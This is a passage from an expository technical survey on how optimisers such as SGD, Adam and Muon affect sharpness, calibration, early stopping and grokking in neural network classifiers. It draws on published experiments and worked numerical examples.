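Among networks trained by the same optimiser with a fixed learning rate, sharper ones tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between the gap and ordinary sharpness ranged from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for SGD. For adaptive sharpness, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.69, so adaptive sharpness accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in the gap.

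The relationship between sharpness and generalisation does not carry over from one optimiser to another. With a decaying learning rate, Adam's solutions were 35 times as sharp as SGD's by the ordinary measure, yet both had the same validation accuracy and almost the same generalisation gap. Muon had the highest adaptive sharpness and the highest accuracy. With a fixed learning rate, Adam's solutions were about twice as sharp as SGD's by the ordinary measure, but its gap was smaller.

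Čović and colleagues also did not find the expected correlation within each optimiser when the learning rate decayed. This may be partly because the gaps hardly varied, with standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. With a fixed learning rate, SGD's gap had a standard deviation of 5 points, so a few poor runs could have produced much of its correlation. Most people who train image classifiers use a decaying rate, so the decaying-rate results are more relevant for comparing Adam with SGD.

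So Adam did reach sharper solutions than SGD in this experiment, but they did not generalise noticeably worse.

### Changing sharpness without changing the network

Comparisons between optimisers fail partly because sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. In the model with two weights, the solutions (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) make the same predictions on any data, but the second is eight times as sharp. Dinh and colleagues made this objection for deep networks in 2017. Ignoring biases, multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by a positive constant and dividing those of the next by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, but it can make a flat solution sharp.

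Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem, because changing both weights by 1% has the same effect on the product at (4, 0.25) as at (1, 1). But it does not make optimisers fully comparable. In the Airbench runs, each optimiser's networks still formed a separate cluster, with different adaptive sharpness at similar gaps.

Zhou and colleagues reply that rescaling layers cannot make every sharp solution flat, because it leaves the ratios between curvatures within a layer unchanged. Cattaneo and Shigida point out that training methods that penalise ordinary sharpness often improve generalisation, even though the measure depends on scale. These replies are reasonable grounds for using sharpness to compare settings of one optimiser on one network, but not for treating a sharpness difference between Adam and SGD as the cause of a difference in test error.

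Cross-entropy adds a difficulty, because its curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the probability of the correct class. If a linear classifier's weights grow fivefold, a training example's margin might rise from 2 to 10, which reduces its contribution to sharpness more than 2,000-fold. Even after adjusting for the larger weights, the curvature falls about 90-fold. Meanwhile, the loss on a test example with a margin of −2 rises from 2.1 to 10. A solution can therefore have low sharpness but a high test loss and poor calibration.

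## Calibration of image classifiers trained with SGD, AdamW and Muon

A network can have a high test loss because it makes many errors or because it is too confident in a few. Measuring calibration helps to tell these cases apart. A network's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

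$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The example below has 100 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
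| 0.67 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.10. Almost all of it comes from the last bin, where the network is overconfident.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. A network that gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero and a test error of 90%. The ECE also has an upper limit, unlike the loss. If confidence in a wrong answer rises from 99% to 99.999% in a two-class problem, the loss on that example rises from 4.6 to 11.5, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by only 0.01. A network that is completely confident in every prediction has an ECE equal to its test error, and larger logits cannot raise the ECE further. The ECE can therefore level off while the test loss is still rising.

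### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which after training divides all the logits by a single number $T$, chosen to minimise the loss on a validation set. This leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so the predicted classes stay the same. A $T$ above 1 lowers the network's confidence. If the test loss then falls sharply, much of the original loss came from overconfidence.

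For example, suppose a two-class network classifies nine of ten images correctly, each with a margin of 6. The table compares two possible margins for the tenth image, which the network gets wrong. For simplicity, $T$ is fitted to the same ten images.

| | Wrong answer has margin −6 | Wrong answer has margin −12 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 10% | 10% |
| Loss before scaling | 0.602 | 1.202 |
| Best $T$ | 2.7 | 4.5 |
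| Confidence in the correct answers after scaling | 90% | 79% |
| Confidence in the wrong answer after scaling | 90% | 94% |
| Loss after scaling | 0.325 | 0.484 |

In the first case, scaling brings every confidence down to 90%, which matches the accuracy. In the second, it removes 60% of the loss, but no single $T$ suits all ten images, so the network ends up underconfident in its correct answers and still too confident in the wrong one.

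Guo and colleagues measured the effect on real networks, including a 110-layer ResNet and LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s.

| | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 1.664 | 1.656 |

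Scaling removed about a third of the ResNet's loss on each dataset but almost none of LeNet's. On CIFAR-100, LeNet made far more errors than the ResNet, but its loss was only 11% higher before scaling and 59% higher after.

A single temperature $T$ worked about as well as a separate factor for each class, because the fitted factors were nearly equal. The best $T$ rose throughout training on CIFAR-100, as expected when the logits keep growing. Increasing weight decay kept improving the ResNet's calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy.

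*OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) tests an optimiser variant designed to stop a network from lowering its training loss merely by scaling up its outputs. On CIFAR-10, the variant's networks were slightly less overconfident than ordinary SGD networks, with an ECE of 0.161 compared with 0.168, and a required $T$ of 2.66 compared with 2.80. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.015.

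### Calibration error and refinement error

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use the same idea to split the test loss into two parts. Let $L(f)$ be the expected loss of a classifier $f$ on new data, and let $g$ be any function that turns its probabilities into new ones. Then

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g L(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = L(f) - \min_g L(g \circ f)$$

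Calibration error is the part of a network's loss that remapping its predicted probabilities can remove. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible remapping, and it depends on how well the network's outputs distinguish the classes.

This split gives a rough lower limit on the overconfidence in the long SGD run by Soudry and colleagues, which ended with a validation loss of 1.18 and an error of 8.9%. If the network had instead always given 91.1% to its chosen class and divided the rest equally among the other nine, the loss would have been 0.50. The refinement error was therefore at most 0.50, and calibration error accounted for at least 0.68 of the 1.18.

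Estimating the split directly is harder because $g$ can overfit a small dataset. In the second case of the ten-image example, the most extreme confidence belongs to a wrong answer, and a flexible $g$ could reverse that one prediction. The loss would fall to zero, but the rule would probably fail on new images. Berta and colleagues therefore estimate refinement error as the validation loss after temperature scaling, which fits only one number.

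They prove that temperature scaling is enough in a simple case. The two classes are equally common and have Gaussian features with opposite means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A linear classifier has weights $w$, and the best possible weights are $w^*$. Two numbers describe the classifier:

$$c = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}, \qquad a = \frac{w^\top \Sigma w^*}{c}$$

Berta and colleagues call $c$ the confidence level and $a$ the expertise level. The test error is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the classifier is calibrated when $c = a$. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes $c$ but not $a$, so in this model growth of the weights affects only calibration. A change in their direction can also affect refinement. For example, a calibrated classifier with $a = 2.56$ has a test error of 10%. Doubling its weights raises the calibration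 error from zero but leaves the test error and the refinement error unchanged. Setting $T = 2$ then brings the calibration error back to zero.

Calibration error and refinement error need not reach their minimums at the same time. Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, which made the overconfidence easier to see. Refinement error was still falling when the total validation loss reached its minimum, but after that calibration error grew faster than refinement error fell. They suggest this happens because a network's confidence keeps growing after it separates its training data.

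The order can also reverse. In their theory of logistic regression with an L2 penalty, they vary the penalty's strength instead of the training time. As the penalty weakens, the best calibration usually comes before the best refinement if there are many equally informative features. If there are a few informative features among many poor ones, the best refinement comes first.

### When to stop training

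Early stopping means keeping the network from the point in training where a validation measure was best. If that measure is the loss, rising overconfidence can lead people to choose a network whose classification was still improving when it was saved. Berta and colleagues compared three measures for choosing the network. They trained ResNet-18 ten times per dataset, for 300 epochs each time, using SGD with momentum and weight decay. They applied temperature scaling to every selected network before testing it.

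| Dataset | Measure used to select the epoch | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Validation loss | 0.161 | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Validation accuracy | 0.155 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Validation loss after scaling | 0.154 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Validation loss | 1.015 | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Validation accuracy | 1.001 | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Validation loss after scaling | 0.983 | 73.0% |

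On CIFAR-10, selecting by the ordinary loss lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was nearly the same for all three choices, but selecting by the scaled loss gave better probabilities. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the choice made little difference. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) also recommends tracking the loss after temperature scaling. It reports that such corrections can change which of two networks looks better, especially when the data are noisy.

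In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested the choice between loss and accuracy more broadly. They used SGD to train networks with one hidden layer, in nine sizes, on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs. They also trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, without data augmentation. For each run, they measured how far the selected network's test accuracy fell below the best test accuracy at any epoch, as a fraction of that best value.

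They used each validation measure in two ways: to select an epoch after training had run to the end, and to stop training once the measure had not improved for 20 epochs. The table gives the 95th percentile of the shortfall for networks trained on cross-entropy, so only one run in twenty did worse than the value shown. C-Loss is an alternative loss that limits how much one example can contribute.

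| Validation measure | Images, full run | Images, stopped early | Tabular, full run | Tabular, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 18.3% | 18.3% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| C-Loss | 1.6% | 1.6% | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

With a shortfall of 18.3%, a run that reached 80% accuracy at one epoch would have an accuracy of about 65% at the chosen epoch. On images, validation accuracy was a much safer criterion for choosing an epoch than cross-entropy. C-Loss did as well as validation accuracy, perhaps because a few very confident errors cannot dominate it.

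On the tabular datasets, accuracy was the better guide after a full run but worse for deciding when to stop. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. The smallest datasets have 1,000 examples, which leaves about 135 for validation, so one more correct answer changes the accuracy by 0.7 points. The network can easily keep improving for twenty epochs without such a change.

Apicella and colleagues also varied the training loss and used two other measures of classification performance, and no validation measure was best in every case. They did not compare optimisers. Berta and colleagues also used only SGD on images, and they say the optimiser's effect on the two errors has been little explored. Adam can increase margins much faster than gradient descent once a network fits its training data, so its calibration error might start to rise sooner, but neither group tested this.

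### Sharpness and ECE during training

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers. They first trained small fully connected networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and measured the ECE and an approximation to the usual sharpness during training. One of the optimisers was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights.

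The table gives the correlation between ECE and sharpness over the course of training, averaged over four learning rates.

| Optimiser | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

On the training data, ECE and sharpness rose together and later fell together under every optimiser. On the test data, this link held for three optimisers but not for AdamW or Muon. Their correlations varied across learning rates, with standard deviations of 0.15 for AdamW and 0.28 for Muon, so neither correlation differs clearly from zero.

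Muon was the extreme case, with training ECE falling almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues connect this with Muon's unusually large training margins, which make the network's confidence very high on test images too, including those it misclassifies.

These correlations describe how two quantities change together, so a low correlation does not by itself mean poor calibration. A correlation of 0.97 also does not show that sharpness causes miscalibration, because both quantities depend on how far training has progressed. The SAM results suggest that sharpness is not the cause, since SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary SGD did but its training ECE reached a similar peak.

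Morosini and colleagues also tested BulkSGD, which removes the part of each gradient that lies along the directions of highest curvature. Its training ECE had a lower peak, even though its sharpness rose into the thousands. Muon's peak was lower too. The researchers conclude that how an optimiser moves through steep directions matters more for training calibration than whether it ends in a flat region. Muon's lower peak may also have a simpler explanation. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its training ECE is one minus its average confidence, so an optimiser that fits the data sooner and with larger margins will have a lower training ECE.

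### The margin-based bound

Morosini and colleagues explain the link on training data with a bound. Let $m$ be an example's margin, $p_y$ the probability of its correct class and $K$ the number of classes. Then

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; \text{mean}\,(1 - p_y) \;\le\; (K-1)\,\text{mean}\left(e^{-m}\right)$$

The gap between confidence and correctness is $1-p_y$ for a correct prediction. For a wrong one, it is the confidence in the wrong class, which is at most $1-p_y$. Averaging within bins cannot increase these gaps, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because every other class has a logit at least $m$ below the correct class's, so its probability is at most $e^{-m}p_y$.

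The same average of $e^{-m}$, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the logits respond to the weights, is also an upper bound on sharpness. If all the training predictions are correct, the training ECE is also at least $1/K$ times the average of $e^{-m}$. With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every training example, the training ECE is between 0.000005 and 0.0004. As the margins grow, the training ECE therefore approaches zero, and so does sharpness if the response factor stays bounded.

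The bound is much weaker on test data, because a misclassified example has a negative margin, so $e^{-m}$ is greater than 1. With ten classes, any test error above 11% makes the bound exceed 1, the maximum possible ECE. If 1% of the test images have a margin of −10, they add almost 2,000 to the bound but at most 0.01 to the ECE. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound cannot guarantee good calibration when errors remain.

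### ResNet-20 results

For their main comparison, Morosini and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks with each optimiser on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and trained each network for 10,000 steps at a batch size of 128, or about 28 epochs. The last two columns show the results with CalMO, a training loss they designed to improve calibration.

| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Test accuracy with CalMO | Test ECE with CalMO |
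|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.081 | 80.1% | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.061 | 83.2% | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.065 | 81.7% | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.020 | 85.2% | 0.017 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, AdamW had higher accuracy and lower ECE than SGD. The difference in accuracy was large compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in ECE was about the same as the standard deviation of SGD's ECE, 0.021. Muon's ECE was close to AdamW's and no worse than SGD's, so Muon did not stand out here for the severe overconfidence it showed in the small networks.

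The differences in ECE may mostly reflect differences in test error, because ECE was about a third of the test error for SGD, AdamW and Muon. Only SAM had a clearly lower ratio, at 13%.

SGD's accuracy is also low for this dataset. Yao and colleagues reached 94.6% by training a larger ResNet with SGD for 200 epochs. The short runs may have put SGD at a disadvantage, so this comparison is weak evidence that AdamW generally gives better calibration.

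Morosini and colleagues also report each network only at its best validation step. With cross-entropy, this came well before step 10,000, and performance declined afterwards. The results therefore leave out the later period, when test loss and overconfidence would be expected to grow. A network trained with the optimiser that leads at the best step could still deteriorate faster after that step.

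CalMO adds two penalties to cross-entropy. One discourages the network from changing its prediction when an image changes slightly, and the other discourages margins that vary steeply with the input. The penalties are meant to stop margins that are large at the training images from collapsing nearby. CalMO lowered Muon's ECE the most, from 0.065 to 0.019. For SGD and AdamW, focal loss, an existing method that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, reached a lower ECE than CalMO (0.029 and 0.042) but also lower accuracy. These comparisons use ECE without temperature scaling, so they do not show how much of each improvement a simple rescaling could have achieved.

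### Muon's margins and its test loss

Other experiments also found large margins with Muon, but not a higher test loss. Ruan and colleagues measured larger margins with Muon than with Adam in a medium-sized GPT-2 language model. In the small CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Lin trained, Muon's test loss was 0.387, about 10% lower than with AdamW or SGD. On CIFAR-100, its test loss was 1.411, compared with 1.478 for AdamW. Zhang and Lin used label smoothing, which limited overconfidence with all three optimisers.

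*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, including a version in which some classes have a hundred times as many images as others. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs, where both runs in a pair started from the same weights and used the same amount of data. But Muon was more sensitive to its settings. With only one randomly chosen configuration, its expected shortfall on the validation measure was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

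A classifier can have a lower total loss and still be more overconfident if refinement error falls by more than calibration error rises. To find out whether this happens with Muon, researchers would need to compare its test loss with AdamW's both before and after temperature scaling.

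## Test loss that rises and later falls: small networks on parity and arithmetic tasks

In the 4,000-epoch CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, the validation loss was still rising when training ended. On some small tasks with an exact rule, the test loss also rises long after the network has fitted its training set, but it later falls and the network starts to get new examples right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

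Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, observed test loss rising and later falling in a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The training set contained half of the 9,312 possible divisions. Each number was a separate symbol that carried no information about the number's size. They trained the network using Adam without weight decay.

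Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but validation accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step one million. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell, so at step 10,000 the curves would have looked like ordinary overfitting.

Longer training does not always lead to generalisation. On the rule $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the equations in the training set. The delay before generalisation depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a task of combining permutations, when the training set contained 25% to 30% of the equations, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

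The test loss can fall so far because the rule determines the answer to every unseen example. A network that learns the rule makes no test errors, so larger logits lower both the training and test loss. When networks classify photographs, some test errors usually remain, and larger logits can then raise the test loss.

Grokking requires neither Adam nor a deep network. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that it occurs in linear regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay, and that the choice of settings can lengthen or remove the delay before the model generalises.

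### Slingshots under Adam

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the division experiment in *The Slingshot Mechanism* and found that Adam can produce a cycle they call a slingshot, which begins after the network fits its training data. The norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly while the training loss is tiny. Then the training loss spikes, the network misclassifies some training examples, and the norm levels off. Validation accuracy often jumped at these spikes.

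Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with AdaGrad or SGD. This suggests that Adam's shrinking denominator causes them, as it does the loss spikes that Bai and colleagues studied. As $v_t$ shrinks, the effective learning rate $\eta/(\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon)$ rises towards $\eta/\varepsilon$, which is 100,000 at the default settings. AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients can never shrink, and SGD has no such denominator.

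Thilak and colleagues suggest that the norm grows until the loss surface curves too steeply for steps of this size, and that these steps then throw the weights into a different region. Ignoring momentum, gradient descent at a rate of $\eta/\varepsilon$ is stable only where the curvature is below $2\varepsilon/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 at the default ε of 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 at an ε of 10⁻⁵. The curvature along Adam's steps did peak briefly at the spikes. An ε of 10⁻⁵ removed the spikes, but the network then also failed to generalise within 500,000 steps.

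The network can generalise without the spikes. When Thilak and colleagues added weight decay, it generalised about as well, much sooner and without instability.

### Spikes on sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, the input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether a few specific bits contain an odd number of ones. With 40 bits, of which 3 are relevant, there are 9,880 possible rules, and the network has to find the right one from examples. Training loss and weight norm also spiked in a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained using AdamW at a learning rate of 0.01. Test loss often dropped suddenly at the same time.

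The mechanism is clearest with hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every training margin reaches 1. The gradient is then zero too, and only weight decay still changes the weights. Adam's running average of gradients fades within about a hundred steps, while its running average of squared gradients takes thousands of steps to fade.

Eventually, the weights shrink enough that a training margin falls below 1, and the gradient becomes nonzero again. If both of Adam's running averages are close to zero by then, the first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate at the default β1 and β2, as it is for a rare feature. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps. These steps enlarge the weights, because shrinkage had lowered the margin.

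Resetting AdamW's averages just before a spike should prevent the oversized steps. In one run, this made the spikes much smaller, but the final test loss was higher than without the resets.

In 100 runs with cross-entropy, the logarithm of the test loss fell by a median of 0.44 across a spike, compared with 0.04 over equally long periods without one. Random jumps of the same size lowered it by 0.37, which was not statistically significantly different from the effect of spikes. Much of the benefit of a spike may therefore come from moving the weights a long way in any direction.

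The explanation fits cross-entropy less well, because the gradient never vanishes completely and weight decay works against it. The explanation also requires weight decay to bring the gradient back. In this small network, the spikes did not appear without weight decay, but Thilak and colleagues saw them in larger networks trained without it.

### Rounding errors that stop learning

Without weight decay, many networks never generalise on these tasks. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the logits, which keep growing after the network fits the training data perfectly, until the computer's arithmetic is no longer precise enough to handle them.

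Most training uses 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so adding anything much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax adds up one exponential per class. Once the correct class's logit exceeds the others by more than about 16, the other classes no longer change the sum. The table shows the effect with two classes.

| Margin | Exact loss | Computed loss | Computed gradient, correct logit | Computed gradient, wrong logit |
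|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 17 | 0.00000004 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000004 |

Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, using 40% of the equations for training and AdamW without weight decay. Test accuracy never rose above chance. With more training data, accuracy began to rise but stopped once rounding errors occurred. These errors occurred later when the softmax used 64-bit numbers, which allow margins of about 36.

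To test whether the missing gradients were enough to stop learning, they removed the correct class's gradient in a network that was already generalising, and its progress stopped. They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks then generalised without weight decay, even though their weight norms increased substantially, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking.

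The logits grow because, once the network fits the training data perfectly, the gradient points largely along the existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weight direction reached 0.9. In a network without biases, a step in that direction only scales up the logits and changes no predictions.

Prieto and colleagues therefore removed that part of the gradient, keeping only

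$$g_\perp = g - \frac{w \cdot g}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

For example, with weights (3, 4) and a gradient of (−5, 0), removing the part of the gradient parallel to the weights leaves (−3.2, 2.4), which is at right angles to the weights. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained by SGD with this change reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Versions of AdamW with the same change also generalised quickly.

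The stall also occurred under SGD when Prieto and colleagues divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient, which keeps the steps large as the loss shrinks, so it is not specific to Adam. With plain SGD, the updates became so small that rounding left many weights unchanged, which can also stop learning.

### Rounding errors that trigger spikes

The same rounding can also set off a slingshot, as *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains. The gradients for the different classes normally sum to zero, but softmax collapse removes the correct class's negative gradient and leaves the small positive ones. The average of the last layer's class weights then drifts away from the average of the features entering the layer. This drift pushes the features in the opposite direction, and both averages grow exponentially.

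The growth eventually lowers some training example's margin below 16, and that example's gradient returns while Adam's denominator is tiny. Liu and colleagues calculate the step Adam takes when a gradient jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, with a learning rate of 0.001, β1 of 0.9 and β2 of 0.95. The table extends their calculation to larger values of ε and includes what they observed in training.

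| ε | Calculated step | Spikes observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | Regular |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000014 | Less frequent |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0000015 | None |

The step of 0.0004 matches the updates measured at a spike, which were about 40 times larger than those just before it. It is still smaller than the learning rate, so the damage comes from many weights moving by this amount at the same time.

Computing only the loss in 64-bit numbers removed the spikes, as did adjusting the gradients so that they again summed to zero. Both results support rounding as the trigger. They are hard to explain by curvature alone, because curvature approaches zero under cross-entropy as the network becomes more confident. In a very narrow network, 64-bit arithmetic removed the late spikes but left earlier oscillations, which curvature probably caused.

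Training can also become unstable without rounding in the softmax. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits using squared error, which involves no softmax. With default Adam, the training loss still became very unstable. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ stabilised it, and so did AMSGrad, a variant of Adam whose denominator cannot shrink. The hinge-loss spikes on sparse parity did not depend on rounding either. In all these cases, the gradient grows again after Adam's denominator has become very small.

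### The size of the weights and the size of the logits

Larger weights usually produce larger logits, so it is hard to tell which of them delays generalisation. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the two on modular addition by holding the total weight norm at a chosen value during training and dividing the logits by a fixed temperature before computing the loss.

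Raising the norm by 15% increased the median time to generalise from 3,675 to 12,600 steps on addition modulo 59. Restoring the logits to their original size while keeping the higher norm removed 83% of the extra delay, and 89% on addition modulo 97. Across twelve combinations of norm and temperature, logit size alone explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the delay, and including the norm added only one or two percentage points. With squared error, the norm had a smaller effect that did not come from changes in the logits.

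An experiment on photographs fits this distinction. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) tested the orthogonal gradient on CIFAR-10, in the ResNet-18 runs whose calibration the previous section described. He trained on 10% of the images for 100 epochs using SGD with momentum and weight decay, with 20 random seeds.

| | SGD | SGD with orthogonal gradient |
|---|---|---|
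| Test accuracy | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| Test loss | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| Largest logit, on average | 13.58 | 13.03 |
| Final weight norm | 79.69 | 79.72 |

The logits shrank, but the weight norms did not differ, so the method cannot have lowered the test loss simply by keeping the weights small. There are good reasons why the norms would match. Weight decay restrained the weights in both sets of runs, and a step at right angles to the weights still lengthens them slightly, because

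$$\|w - \eta g_\perp\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_\perp\|^2$$

The total norm could also hide a change in the last layer, which affects the logits directly.

The evidence for a lower loss is modest (p = 0.05), but the difference in logits is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a larger network, a WideResNet trained with five seeds, the loss fell more, from 1.05 to 0.88, again without a clear change in accuracy. Both comparisons used SGD, so they do not show how much the change would help Adam.

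### How much carries over to image classifiers

Image classifiers can develop the same rounding errors and spikes as the arithmetic networks, but a late recovery on new images is much harder to find. When Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with full batches and no weight decay, spikes occurred in all 20 runs of a fully connected network, two VGG networks and a vision transformer, but a ResNet-18 had none.

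Ordinary training seldom reaches this stage. In a VGG trained on batches of 256, about half of the images had a computed loss of exactly zero after a million steps (roughly 5,000 epochs), but no spikes had occurred. The remaining images kept the gradients large enough to stop Adam's denominator from collapsing. Weight decay also prevents spikes by limiting the logits. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in test loss during a typical run of a few hundred epochs.

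Arithmetic tasks also make memorisation unusually easy. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the 113 separate input symbols with short binary codes, training and test accuracy rose together. Grokking is not confined to arithmetic, however, as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images in *Omnigrok*. Prieto and colleagues ran a related experiment on MNIST digits, starting from weights 100 times their usual size. Test accuracy improved late in training with weight decay, but without it, rounding errors eventually affected every training example and stopped further progress.

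Results with more usual starting weights are mixed. Thilak and colleagues trained vision transformers on between 10,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, without weight decay. The best test accuracy usually came after the first slingshot, though with some settings it came before. Hedges extended one ResNet-18 run with SGD and one with the orthogonal gradient to 1,000 epochs. Test accuracy was 70.5% with SGD and 65.8% with the orthogonal gradient, both well below the averages after 100 epochs. Neither run showed any sign of grokking, though a single seed is weak evidence.

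The orthogonal gradient also matters less when there is more training data. *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* applies it to images, some of which have the wrong label.

With 500 training examples, this 2026 paper reports that the projection gave a lower weight norm than ordinary Adam. With 48,000, the gradient was already almost at right angles to the weights, so the projection changed little. Prieto and colleagues found similarly small effects with a ResNet-18 on full datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.2% with or without the projection, and accuracy on ImageNet was 69.0% with it and 69.3% without it. The projection clearly helped only on CIFAR-100, where it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 62.7%.

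These numerical problems largely explain one reported case of grokking in image classifiers. Earlier work had found that networks trained long after they fit their training data perfectly suddenly begin to resist adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to cause errors. The attack used follows the gradient of the loss, and van den Beemt and colleagues show that softmax collapse makes this gradient uninformative. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for a million steps, and its accuracy under the standard attack rose sharply late in training. When they rescaled the logits before attacking, to avoid the rounding errors, almost none of that accuracy remained. Small MNIST networks kept some resistance after spikes, possibly because many of their units had stopped responding to any training image, which left a simpler network.
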